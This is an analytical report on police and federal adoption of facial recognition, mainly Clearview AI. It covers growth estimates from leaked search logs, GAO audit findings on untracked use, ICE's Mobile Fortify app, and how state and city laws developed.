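Six days later the detective received an invitation to create an account, which would take "one minute". A message a minute afterwards advised him to search a lot and try to reach 100 searches, to send Clearview the names and e-mail addresses of colleagues so that it could sign them up too, and, if he liked the tool at the end of the trial, to put the company in touch with whoever handled purchasing. BuzzFeed compares this sales strategy to the way software firms such as Slack and Dropbox win over individual employees, who then press their employer for the paid version.

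Invitations to use Clearview could multiply quickly. An e-mail to police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, in September 2019 pointed out the app's "Invite User" button and told officers to refer as many people as they wanted, Haskins and Mac reported in BuzzFeed. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried Clearview on a peer's recommendation, then found that a detective in the same department was already using it. None of this required a supervisor's consent between summer 2019 and February 2020.

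Clearview trials could run well past the advertised 30 days. The company wrote in its FAQ, "We will not automatically shut off your account after 30 days". In January 2020, half a year after his invitation, the Massachusetts detective was still getting e-mails about his unlimited searches, including one that suggested he try a selfie, his friends or a celebrity. A Tacoma officer's trial lasted a year, from November 2019 to November 2020, and included nearly 800 searches. New York's formal test ended on 6 March 2019 without a contract, but officers kept searching and signing up until at least late February 2020. A department that had decided not to buy Clearview could easily believe its officers had stopped using it when they had not.

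Users also lobbied for a purchase. A detective in New York's facial recognition unit promised Ton-That to do all he could to get the department to sign. In Alameda, California, an officer warned Schwartz in August 2019 that a paid contract faced "an uphill battle", and Schwartz wrote back asking whether officials would really let politics stand in the way of a life-saving tool. (Alameda's council banned the technology that December, and some officers carried on regardless.)

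Clearview's low price helped it spread. Atlanta's police paid $6,000 for three one-year licences, while rival bidders had asked for $42,000 and for $75,000 a year. More than half of the chiefs without face recognition in Oliver and Kugler's survey said it cost too much, and Clearview had removed most of that obstacle. Some trials led to purchases. Green Bay agreed to a $3,000 licence, and a campus police force in Chicago tried the tool in March 2019 and bought it in August, according to the Daily Dot, a news site. Many other trials ended with no sale. Forest Park, Illinois, stopped when its trial expired, and Utah's public safety department turned Clearview down because it could not establish where the photographs came from. In a database of government contracts, BuzzFeed found only 12 police deals in January 2020, when Clearview was claiming more than 600 agencies. The database may well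 have gaps, but the difference fits BuzzFeed's finding that most organisations in the logs were on free trials, so a count of purchases would have missed nearly all of the spread.

### What changed after March 2020

Clearview's public rules had been stricter than what it told officers by e-mail. In January 2020 a company blog post said that officers were "required" to have a supervisor's permission before opening an account, but four months earlier the company had told Green Bay's officers to invite anyone they liked. After March 2020 Clearview did start requiring a superior's approval for a trial, as well as an administrator to monitor use. Tuccille (2021), writing in the magazine Reason, quotes revised trial terms that demand a supervisor's authorisation. From March 2021 Clearview also told officers on its website to give a case number before each search.

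In December 2018 a New York deputy inspector told Clearview's founders that the department would need each search logged with a case number and the searcher's name, "to avoid misuse on our end". Clearview later added a search history, but it did not require case numbers until 27 months after the request. By then the logs held hundreds of thousands of searches.

No federal law regulated face recognition in early 2020, so for most American police the first limit on Clearview trials came from the company itself, under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity. Trials had gone unchecked for only about eight months, but by then staff at some 1,800 agencies had the tool. The limit's effect on existing accounts is doubtful, as the Tacoma trial shows. Clearview accepted a firmer limit in May 2022, when it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement barred the company from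 licensing its database to most private businesses, or to government employees acting outside their official capacity.

### Why 600 and 1,803 can both be right

Clearview's own agency counts were never audited, and the wording kept changing. Set out in order with the logs, they look like this.

| Date | Agencies | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | over 120 | agencies that "have used" Clearview | ACLU of Massachusetts |
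| August 2019 | about 200 | agencies using it, in an Atlanta record | MuckRock |
| November 2019 | over 500 | agencies that "have used" it | ACLU of Massachusetts |
| January 2020 | over 600 | agencies on trials or paid contracts | Haskins and Mac |
| January 2020 | over 1,000 | an investor's claim | Haskins and Mac |
| February 2020 | 1,803 | US public bodies with at least one search | BuzzFeed News |
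| March 2021 | 3,100 | agencies that had used it, according to Ton-That | BuzzFeed News |
| March 2022 | 3,100 | "clients" | Biometric Update |
| March 2023 | "hundreds" | police forces that use it, according to Ton-That | BBC |

The doubling time shows which of these numbers belong together. If a count rises from $N_1$ to $N_2$ over a period $\Delta t$, it doubles every

$$T=\Delta t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln (N_2/N_1)} .$$

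The company's count of agencies rose from 120 in July 2019 to 500 in November, just over four months later, so it doubled about every two months. The rise from 500 to the logs' 1,803 in late February implies about the same doubling time. At that rate, Clearview would have had roughly 1,100 agencies in mid-January, which agrees with the investor's figure but not with the company's figure of 600.

The two numbers probably differ because they measure different things. Growth alone cannot explain the gap, since getting from 600 in mid-January to 1,803 at the end of February would have required the count to double every 25 days, more than twice as fast as before. According to Haskins and Mac, the 600 referred to agencies on trials or paid contracts at the time, whereas BuzzFeed counted every agency with a search since 2018. If one officer in a department tried the tool in September 2019 and lost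 interest, BuzzFeed would count that department, but the company could leave it out of its January figure. BuzzFeed also included universities and public defenders, which a count of law enforcement agencies would exclude. The company may also have been repeating an old number, since "more than 600" would still be true if the count had reached 1,803.

The choice of starting figure changes the estimated growth rate. The company's two statements, 600 agencies in January 2020 and 3,100 in March 2021, give a doubling time of six months. The logs' figure of 1,803, like the 3,100, counts agencies that had ever used the tool, and starting from it gives 17 months. Growth had slowed sharply from 2019, when the number doubled every two months. The new checks on trials may have caused the slowdown, but the pandemic, the lawsuits and a shrinking pool of interested officers all came in the same year, and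 yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

After March 2021 the published count stopped changing, but the description of what it counted changed. Ton-That had said that 3,100 agencies had used the software. Within a year, Biometric Update reported 3,100 "clients", and a summary of that report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2022) then said that 3,100 agencies "have purchased" the software. Older figures also stayed in circulation. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Clearview AI* from January 2021 gives 2,400 users, and Gizmodo's *Cops Used Creepy Clearview AI a Million Times, CEO Says* still gave "at least 2,400" agencies in March 2023. That week Ton-That spoke of hundreds of police forces, which is probably closer to the number of paying customers at the time.

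Clearview's revenue does not show whether 3,100 agencies were paying for its service. In February 2025 Biometric Update reported annual recurring revenue of $16 million. That is about $5,200 per agency, close to the $4,000 that Fort Wayne, Indiana, had paid for a year. But a few hundred local forces and some large federal contracts could bring in the same total.

### Searches kept growing

The company has given two totals for searches. In March 2023 Ton-That told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million for US police, a figure no police force has confirmed. In June 2024 he gave a figure of 2 million in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Smalley, in *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*, wrote that searches had "doubled to 2 million over the past year", which could mean 2 million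 in a single year.

The figures of 1 million and 2 million searches are almost certainly running totals. The BBC described what Clearview "has run" to date, and Biometric Update compared the 2 million directly with the earlier 1 million. The 340,000 searches recorded in the logs by February 2020 are a plausible earlier point in the same series. If police had run 2 million searches in the latest year alone, Clearview would have had a total of about 3 million to announce, and it has usually publicized its large numbers.

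| What grew | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that had used it | 120 (July 2019) | 1,803 (February 2020) | 2 months |
| Agencies that had used it | 1,803 (February 2020) | 3,100 (March 2021) | 17 months |
| Agencies, as published | 3,100 (March 2021) | 3,100 (March 2022) | no growth |
| Searches to date | 340,000 (February 2020) | 1 million (March 2023) | 24 months |
| Searches to date | 1 million (March 2023) | 2 million (June 2024) | 15 months |
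| Images in the gallery | 3 billion (January 2020) | 20 billion (March 2022) | 9.5 months |
| Images in the gallery | 20 billion (March 2022) | 40 billion (November 2023) | 20 months |

Police searches sped up, which is hard to see in a running total. Police ran about 660,000 searches in the 37 months to March 2023, or 18,000 a month, and a million in the next 15 months, or 67,000 a month. Between the midpoints of the two periods, the monthly rate doubled about every 14 months. Half of all searches up to June 2024 took place after March 2023, two years after the number of agencies reached its last published value. A forecaster who followed only the number of agencies would have concluded that the spread was over in 2021.

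Some of the growth may have come from outside the US. The million searches reported by the BBC were by US police, whereas the 2024 figure was for law enforcement in general. By late 2023, Ukrainian agencies had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers. If the company included such searches, US police use grew by less than the difference between the two figures.

Miami's police had run over 3,000 searches by February 2020, but in 2023 an assistant chief told the BBC that his team ran about 450 a year. Many of the early searches were probably experiments. At Miami's later rate, it would take almost 1,800 agencies to produce 67,000 searches a month. With only hundreds of forces using the tool, the average force would have to run more searches than Miami's, so a few very heavy users, probably including federal agencies, must account for much of the total.

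Clearview does not seem to have published a newer total for agencies or searches. If searches had kept doubling every 15 months, the total would have reached about 7 million by September 2026, but nothing public confirms or rules that out. The available signs point to more use. The company called 2024 its year of greatest growth. In December 2025, Biometric Update reported that Dallas police were considering Clearview searches for lesser crimes such as trespassing and package theft, which would raise the number of searches without adding an agency. Federal business has grown too, with a $9.2 million contract from Immigration and Customs Enforcement in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Purchases are a late sign of use, however. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian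 Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts.

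## Federal audits: agencies that did not know what their staff used

Federal law enforcement agencies have an outside auditor, which most town police departments lack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined federal agencies' use of face search in 2016, 2021 and 2023. Each time it found that staff had begun searching before their agencies finished the privacy checks that federal rules require. In 2021 it also found that thirteen agencies did not know which outside systems their employees were using.

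### The FBI in 2016

GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016) covers the FBI's photo system and FACE Services, the bureau's in-house search unit. Auditors read the FBI's policies and manuals and interviewed officials there, at other federal agencies and in two states.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency that develops technology for collecting personal information to write a privacy impact assessment, which describes the data and the risks. FACE Services began searching in August 2011, and the Justice Department approved its assessment 45 months later, in May 2015. The photo system had an assessment from 2008, but the FBI was slow to revise it after major changes, and the department approved the new one in September 2015. The law also requires a public notice about the records an agency keeps. The department published that notice on 5 May 2016, about five years after the photo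 system came into use and eleven days before the date on GAO's report.

The FBI had also done little to check accuracy. It had tested whether the right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates, but had not tested shorter lists.

GAO made six recommendations, and the Justice Department agreed outright with only one. When GAO testified to Congress in 2019, the department had carried out one of the three that concerned privacy. GAO later closed all six, using evidence dated as late as July 2020, more than four years after the report. One recommendation was for the FBI to find out whether the state systems it relied on were accurate enough. The FBI sent a questionnaire to its 21 state partners. Thirteen replied, none raised concerns, and GAO counted the recommendation as carried out.

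### Forty-two agencies answer from memory

The next audit, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), relied entirely on a survey of 42 of the 86 federal agencies that employ armed officers with powers of arrest. GAO asked whether each agency had owned a face recognition system at any time from January 2015 to March 2020, and whether its staff had used someone else's between April 2018 and March 2020. It chose the shorter period for borrowed systems because, when it tested the questions, agencies warned that they did not track such use and that some staff would have to answer from memory.

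Twenty of the 42 agencies had owned or used a system. Three had only their own, twelve used only other organizations' systems, and five did both. Only four of the systems that agencies reported owning were running at the end of March 2020, and they belonged to the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). As with local police, most of the spread came from borrowing. Ten agencies had used Clearview, and ten had used some commercial service on a free trial. The postal inspectors' trial of another vendor, Vigilant Solutions, lasted about ten months in 2017. Sometimes the borrowing was indirect. When the US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person, the state agency ran the search on its own free trial.

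Fourteen federal agencies used face search in criminal investigations, and all of them used systems from outside the federal government. Thirteen had no way of tracking which outside systems their staff used. The exception, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was still drawing up its list of approved tools in November 2020, so probably none of the fourteen had a working record of those systems during the two years the survey covers.

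Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, said they did not track these systems because they did not own them. Postal inspectors likewise said that governing use was the owner's job. But the Pinellas County sheriff, who owned one of the systems IRS investigators could search, did not really audit searches either.

Officials at one agency told the auditors that employees did not use non-federal systems. They then polled their staff and learned that employees had run more than 1,000 searches on one.

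### Checking the answers against the Clearview logs

The leaked Clearview logs run from 2018 to February 2020, almost exactly the period covered by the survey's question about borrowed systems. When GAO's report came out, BuzzFeed News compared it with the logs and reported that the auditors may have missed Clearview use at five agencies: the Capitol Police, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Pentagon's protection force, the federal probation service and the IRS criminal investigators. All five had reported no use of Clearview but appeared in the logs. If the logs are right, staff at 15 or more of the 42 agencies tried Clearview, compared with the ten agencies the survey found.

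Some of that use may have been a single employee trying the app at a conference. GAO would still have counted it, because its definition covered any photo that staff submitted to a vendor for a search.

A survey like this depends on several people in turn. An official at headquarters passes the question to the field offices. Somebody there who has used the tool has to receive it, remember, and be willing to admit to a search that may have broken a rule. With free trials and personal phones, the official has no agency records to check the answers against. Suppose that an agency has $n$ users and that each of them, independently, has a probability $q$ of hearing the question, remembering and owning up. The agency then answers correctly with probability

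$$P=1-(1-q)^n .$$

If $q$ is 0.3, an invented value, an agency with one user answers correctly 30% of the time, one with five users 83% and one with ten users 97%. The last two figures would be lower if colleagues shared a reason to keep quiet. But for any $q$ between 0 and 1, self-report is best at finding agencies where use is already common and worst at finding those where one person has just started. Forecasters most need to count the agencies where use has just started, because there is still time to act early in adoption.

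The answers also went out of date quickly. The Capitol Police and the Fish and Wildlife Service both reported using no commercial service up to March 2020, which may have been true at the time. The Capitol Police then used Clearview after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and in July 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service reported running all of its face searches on one non-government product.

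### Searches before training

For its third audit, GAO studied fewer agencies more closely. It chose seven in the Justice and Homeland Security departments because they had previously reported owning or using face recognition, according to its March 2024 testimony. An agency that had wrongly denied use in the survey was therefore unlikely to be examined again.

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers training records and search counts for four commercial and nonprofit services that the seven agencies used between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven started using the services without requiring training in face recognition. The six that had data ran about 60,000 searches before requiring training, and by April 2023 only two had introduced a requirement. At the FBI, 196 staff had accessed one of the services and ten had completed training, although FBI officials had told the bureau's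 ethics and privacy reviewers that training was required for certain staff. The agency without data was probably CBP, which did not know how much its staff used these services.

| Audit | Main method | Use covered | Public release | Months since the period began | Months since it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | documents and interviews at the FBI and its partners | August 2011 to December 2015 | 15 June 2016 | 58 | 5 |
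| 2021 | questionnaire to 42 agencies | April 2018 to March 2020 | 29 June 2021 | 39 | 15 |
| 2023 | search and training records at seven agencies | October 2019 to March 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 47 | 17 |

Clearview went from 120 agencies to about 1,800 in a little over seven months, half the time between the end of the period covered by GAO's 2021 survey and the report's release. GAO spent two further months preparing a public version after agencies marked parts of the report as sensitive.

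Other auditors are no faster. The TSA was already developing two facial recognition systems for checking passengers' identities in March 2020. In October 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) described an audit of the TSA's facial recognition by Homeland Security's inspector general, who had so far published only a summary of the findings.

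### What became of the recommendations

GAO can recommend changes and follow up on them, but it cannot order an agency to make them. In 2021 it made two recommendations to each of the thirteen agencies without a tracking mechanism, asking them to set one up and then assess the privacy and accuracy risks of the outside systems in use. By March 2026, according to GAO's own list, the agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations, four had lapsed and five were still open.

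Agencies started tracking fairly quickly. The postal inspectors had a reporting tool by October 2021, four months after the report, and the median agency took 16 months. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security finished last, in August 2025. Risk assessments took much longer. The FBI set up tracking in August 2022 but did not give GAO its assessments of several commercial systems until June 2025.

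The four lapsed recommendations all concern risk assessments at agencies that told GAO they no longer used outside systems. IRS investigators have needed a director's approval for each use since December 2022, and officials said in May 2024 that nobody had used such a system since. The Capitol Police introduced a recording procedure in June 2023 and had recorded no uses by August 2024. Perhaps staff lost interest once they had to ask. Some may also have continued without asking, as officers in Alameda did after their city's ban, and an agency's own records would look the same in either case.

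A closed recommendation does not always mean that an agency knows what its staff do. GAO closed its 2021 tracking recommendation to CBP because a June 2022 directive required staff to tell the privacy office about new systems. Fifteen months after the directive, GAO reported that CBP did not know how much its staff used commercial face search. The two findings are consistent because the recommendation asked for a list of systems, not a count of searches.

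The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told GAO that between April 2018 and March 2020 its staff had used Clearview, Vigilant Solutions and systems belonging to state, local and other federal agencies. In 2021 it agreed to GAO's two recommendations, which were to track such use and to assess the risks. In December 2023 the Justice Department, to which ATF belongs, issued an interim policy requiring all its agencies to track face recognition. The department then put the final policy on hold. ATF did not draft its own, and told GAO that it would consider one when the department resumed work or gave other directions. In March 2026, 57 months after the recommendations, ATF still had neither a tracking mechanism nor a risk assessment.

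How long oversight lagged behind ATF's use of facial recognition depends on the kind of oversight. The first audit came 39 months after April 2018, the earliest month in the survey, and the first department-wide rule came after 68 months. After 95 months there was still no working record of use. ATF may have started using the technology before April 2018, in which case all three figures are too low.

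The department's pause only partly explains this. The FBI and the Marshals Service belong to the same department, and both began tracking in 2022 without a departmental policy. ATF had two and a half years to do the same before the interim policy appeared. The Drug Enforcement Administration has the same two recommendations open as ATF, for the same stated reason.

GAO has closed seven of the ten recommendations in its 2023 audit. The other three, two for the Justice Department and one for Homeland Security, concern privacy requirements that the agencies had not met. GAO had also asked the Justice Department for a timetable for its face recognition policy. GAO closed that recommendation when the interim policy came out and still lists it as implemented, although the final policy is on hold.

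### Contracts after 2020

Federal purchases of Clearview grew while these recommendations were pending. Reason's *Facial Recognition* gives a total of at least $3,614,000 for ICE's Clearview contracts, based on records that the news site 404 Media obtained. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project puts the September 2025 contract alone at $9.2 million, so Reason's total must exclude some or all of it.

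Other agencies paid far less. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* lists an $18,000 licence for the FBI and a $75,000 order for the Army, along with agreements at the Marshals Service and CBP. The CBP agreement may be old, because the agency told GAO in June 2024 that it had let its two commercial services expire at the end of September 2023 and had ordered staff to stop using them.

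Contract values are a poor guide to how much agencies search. The FBI's $18,000 licence would come to about $92 for each of the 196 staff that GAO counted on one service. The largest increase in federal use since 2020 came from a phone app that used photographs the government already had, not from buying a service like Clearview.

### An airport system on a phone

ICE officers began using the app, Mobile Fortify, on 20 May 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes how it works. An officer photographs somebody's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check people entering and leaving the country. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with Homeland Security's main biometric database. People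 cannot decline, and the department keeps every photo for 15 years, even if it matches nobody.

GAO had listed the Traveler Verification Service in 2021 as one of the four systems then running. ICE did not have to build a gallery or choose an algorithm, because the app adds a feature to a system the government already owned. ICE wrote in its entry in Homeland Security's AI inventory, which DHS AI Explorer reproduces, that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the software's models because CBP runs them. The IRS had told GAO much the same about systems it borrowed.

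WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by early February 2026, or nearly 12,000 times a month. GAO counted 60,000 searches at six agencies over up to 30 months, or about 2,000 a month. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because GAO counted only searches on commercial and nonprofit services before training became compulsory. Even so, ICE seems to have used this one app several times as often each month as the six agencies together used those services.

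Officials completed one privacy review before the launch, a privacy threshold analysis in February 2025. Agencies use this short form to decide whether they need a full assessment. In a letter, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other campaign groups pointed out that the form marks a full assessment as required, and that ICE had never done one specifically for the app (EPIC, 2025).

Two department-wide policies disappeared from Homeland Security's website in the same month. One was Directive 026-11, dated 11 September 2023, the day before GAO released its third audit. It barred indiscriminate or wide-scale monitoring with face recognition. Under the directive, a face match should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes most immigration arrests. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture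 technologies* dates its disappearance to shortly after 14 February. Homeland Security called the removal routine website maintenance. In May 2025, staff of the federal privacy oversight board reported that the department would not clarify whether the directive still applied.

The other policy governed the department's mobile apps. It called for a full privacy impact assessment of any app that collects biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website* records that EPIC alleges in a lawsuit that the department rescinded the policy around 25 February 2025. If so, the department dropped the rule that most clearly required a full assessment about three months before the app went into use.

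| Tool | In use by | Review | Timing of the review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's FACE Services | August 2011 | privacy assessment, May 2015 | 45 months after | GAO |
| ICE, outside face search services | March 2020 | privacy assessment, May 2020 | at least six weeks after | GAO |
| Secret Service, outside systems | March 2020 | privacy assessment, September 2024 | at least four years after | GAO |
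| CBP, commercial services | March 2020 | privacy assessment, given to GAO in November 2024 | over four years after | GAO |
| FBI, commercial services | March 2020 | risk assessments, given to GAO in June 2025 | about five years after | GAO |
| ICE's Mobile Fortify | May 2025 | threshold analysis, February 2025 | three months before | Immigration Policy Tracking Project |
| ICE's Mobile Fortify | May 2025 | AI impact assessment | unfinished after eight months | FedScoop |

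For four of the tools, the date in the second column is the end of the survey period, so their real delays are longer unless the agencies wrote the documents well before GAO saw them. CBP gave GAO its assessment more than a year after letting its commercial services expire.

Newer rules from the White House budget office require the AI impact assessment in the last row. Agencies must test any AI tool that could seriously affect people's rights, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported in January that ICE was still working on the app's impact assessment and monitoring, and had no appeal process.

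Homeland Security did not update its inventory until July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had by then filled in most of the missing safeguards for its high-impact tools, but had also reclassified some tools so that the requirements no longer applied. ICE moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from most of the requirements, and deleted the safeguard entries. The department also downgraded a visa database that officials search with face recognition, because it said the results are not the main basis for any decision.

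### The same technology for local police

ICE has since extended phone-based face scanning to local police through an app called the ICE Task Force Module. The app launched on 24 September 2025, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) revealed more than eight months later, on 5 June 2026, in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify Immigration Status*. A local officer who scans a face sees either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The app searches more than 250 million government records, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

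Officers in the ICE programme would probably use the app, and about 1,300 police agencies take part. That is roughly 7% of all US state and local agencies, and nearly three-quarters as many as appear in the Clearview logs. ICE could give them all access at once, as Pennsylvania did with its shared system. The number that have used the app is not public, and Homeland Security declined to tell NPR how police use it.

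## US state and city rules: when they came and what use was recorded afterwards

Congress has passed no law on police face search, so the binding limits on American police have come from states, cities and courts. Oregon passed the first state law in 2017, sixteen years after Pinellas County began setting up its system. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts fifteen states with some kind of limit by the end of 2024. Virginia and Detroit have official figures for police use under their rules. Virginia's departments reported no searches for 2023 and 2024, and Detroit's police went from 139 searches in 2021 to nine in 2025. Elsewhere, officers in several cities with bans kept using face search or asked another force to run it for them.

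### Body cameras first, then city bans

Oregon's law prohibits police from combining facial recognition with body cameras, but detectives could still run searches on stills from a shop's camera. California passed a similar law in 2019. According to California Globe, a news site, it took effect in 2020 and was to last three years while the technology became more accurate. It expired in January 2023, and two years later Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, reported that the state had not replaced it.

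Cities went much further. San Francisco's ban of May 2019 was the first in the country. The ban makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June. ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reported that Oakland's council voted on 16 July for a ban that also covers software run by other police agencies. Neighboring Alameda passed its resolution in December but let its police work with face recognition data from an outside agency such as the FBI, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), a group that campaigns for states' powers.

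That difference in wording matters because most American police departments never owned a facial recognition system. If a ban covers only buying or running the software, a detective can still e-mail a photograph to a neighboring county for a search. The written rules in San Francisco and Oakland banned such requests, while Alameda's only partly banned them.

Washington passed the first state law to sharply curb police use, which Governor Jay Inslee signed on 31 March 2020, according to The Star's *Washington State signs facial recognition curbs into law; critics want ban* (2020). Vermont adopted a near-complete ban, with an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of minors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In Maine, civil liberties campaigners and the state police negotiated a compromise. Both chambers passed it unanimously in 2021, and it became law without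 action by the governor, the ACLU of Maine reported. It prohibits face recognition in most of state government and strictly regulates police use.

Montana (2023) and Utah (2024) then became the first states with a full warrant requirement. Under Montana's law, police need probable cause that the unknown person committed a serious crime, was its victim or witnessed it, though they may also search to find a missing person or identify a body, according to Arizmendi in *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Laperruque argues that such a rule would hardly hinder honest investigators, because most useful searches start from a picture of somebody committing a crime, which is itself probable cause. The rule would mainly stop police from searching the faces of protesters or worshippers. If that is right, forecasters should expect a warrant requirement to hardly change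 the number of ordinary searches. Laperruque also sees a weakness in Montana's version, because one assault at a large protest could make everyone nearby a potential witness.

| Date | Place | Rule | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Oregon | no face recognition with body cameras | still in force |
| May 2019 | San Francisco | ban on use by city departments, including results from others | voters allowed police drones with face recognition, March 2024 |
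| June 2019 | Somerville, Massachusetts | ban | |
| July 2019 | Oakland | ban, including other agencies' software | |
| December 2019 | Alameda | ban, with an exception for outside agencies' data | some officers kept searching |
| January 2020 | California | no face recognition with body cameras | expired January 2023 |
| January 2020 | New Jersey | attorney general's order against Clearview | |
| March 2020 | Washington state | first broad state law | |
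| December 2020 | New Orleans | ban | council allowed searches for violent crimes, July 2022 |
| 2021 | Virginia | local police barred | replaced by conditions, 2022 |
| 2021 | Maine | most government use banned, police use limited | |
| 2023 | Montana | warrant, serious crimes only, notice to defendants | |
| 2023 | New Jersey | court ruling that defendants must be told | |
| 2024 | Maryland | serious crimes only, notice to defendants | |
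| 2024 | Utah | warrant added to an earlier serious-crime limit | |
| July 2024 | New Hampshire | no real-time identification in public without a warrant | |
| August 2024 | Detroit | limits on arrests and photo line-ups, after a lawsuit | |

Bans were easier to undo than the other rules. New Orleans kept its ban for about nineteen months, and Virginia replaced its ban within about a year. By then a run of local and state bans had stalled, and the new Virginia law mostly offered guidelines that allowed broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. San Francisco's ban has lasted, though the March 2024 ballot measure lets police fly drones equipped with face recognition, according to SFist (2024).

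### Counting the states

Laperruque's maps show one state with a limit in 2017, five by 2019, 13 by 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. The accompanying text gives "a dozen" for 2022, but 13 fits the 2024 total, since Montana and New Jersey joined in 2023, Maryland joined in 2024 and California dropped out.

The count therefore grew fastest between 2019 and 2022, when eight states joined, and growth has nearly stopped since. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, gave "at least 15" in spring 2026, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives fifteen. No further state seems to have joined by late 2026. New Hampshire's House killed a warrant bill in March, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1283 (2026)* (2026). Minnesota legislators introduced a complete ban on state and local use in February, according to Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition*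 (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Surveillance Technology by Law Enforcement* summarises a bill that would require warrants from July 2027. All three states were already among the fifteen, so none of these bills could have raised the count.

Other published totals count different things. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions in December 2025. The gap between 13 and 15 states is probably due to different definitions. New Jersey's limit, for example, comes from a court ruling, which a list of laws would leave out. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a figure of 23 states, but it refers to laws that restrict how companies collect biometric data. Using it as a count of states with police rules would overstate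 the total by half.

Rules stopped spreading earlier among cities and counties. In May 2021, the Associated Press counted at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities that limited government use of facial recognition, in a story The Star published as *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021). The industry's late-2025 count of 23 local jurisdictions is hardly higher, although the two lists may use different criteria.

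The fifteen states also differ widely in what they require. By Laperruque's count, seven forbid arrests based on a match alone, six limit searches to serious crimes, five require notice to defendants, four require a warrant, probable cause or a court order, and two set standards for testing the software. Oregon is on the list only for its body-camera rule. About a quarter of Americans live in the fifteen states, which do not include Florida, Pennsylvania or Ohio, all of which have large shared systems.

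### Six days in New Jersey

The New York Times revealed what Clearview was doing on 18 January 2020. Six days later New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told the state's county prosecutors that police should stop using Clearview. He could do this without a vote because New Jersey's attorney general can give orders to police throughout the state.

New Jersey's courts and legislature took far longer than its attorney general. In 2023 an appeals court ruled in *New Jersey v. Arteaga* that police must tell defendants when they have used face recognition, since details such as a poor probe photo or a long list of other candidates might help the defence. In November 2026, almost seven years after the attorney general acted, the state still had no statute. Two bills then before the legislature would only have the attorney general study police use of face recognition and other AI tools and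 recommend policies, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026). The bills' sponsors wanted to understand how police use the technology before deciding on limits.

The order came quickly partly because it was narrow: it covered one company's product, and detectives could still search the state's own photographs. Statutes elsewhere covered more and came later. Garvie and colleagues described police use of facial recognition as a whole in October 2016. Washington's law came 41 months after that, and Maryland's came more than seven years after.

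### Virginia: a duty to report, and nothing reported

Virginia is the best test of what police report when the law requires it. Its 2022 law let local police use face recognition again from January 2023 if they adopted the state police's model policy or a stricter one. By 1 April each year, every department that had used the technology had to publish a report that included each user's full search history, the numbers of searches and leads, the types of crime, the demographics of the people searched for and any unauthorised access. Departments could leave out information that might compromise sensitive criminal justice work.

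The state's Department of Criminal Justice Services then had to analyse the results and recommend improvements. Its report, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), records that no local or campus department reported any use in 2023 or 2024. Officials also checked departments' websites and social media pages and found no mention of use. The state police had access to a DataWorks Plus system for more than two years but reported no searches in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and gave it up in March 2024.

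Officials suspected that the blank returns needed explaining, so in May and June 2025 they surveyed 199 departments. They received 164 replies, of which 154 were usable. The survey asked specifically about searches through another police agency, a regional information-sharing network or a commercial vendor, which removed the ambiguity that may have misled chiefs in Oliver and Kugler's survey. Three departments said they had used face recognition, and none of them had reported it. Two had not done so because the investigations were still open, and the third did not know about the duty to report.

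The other 151 departments explained why they had not used it, and could give more than one reason. Of them, 132 said they had never considered it.

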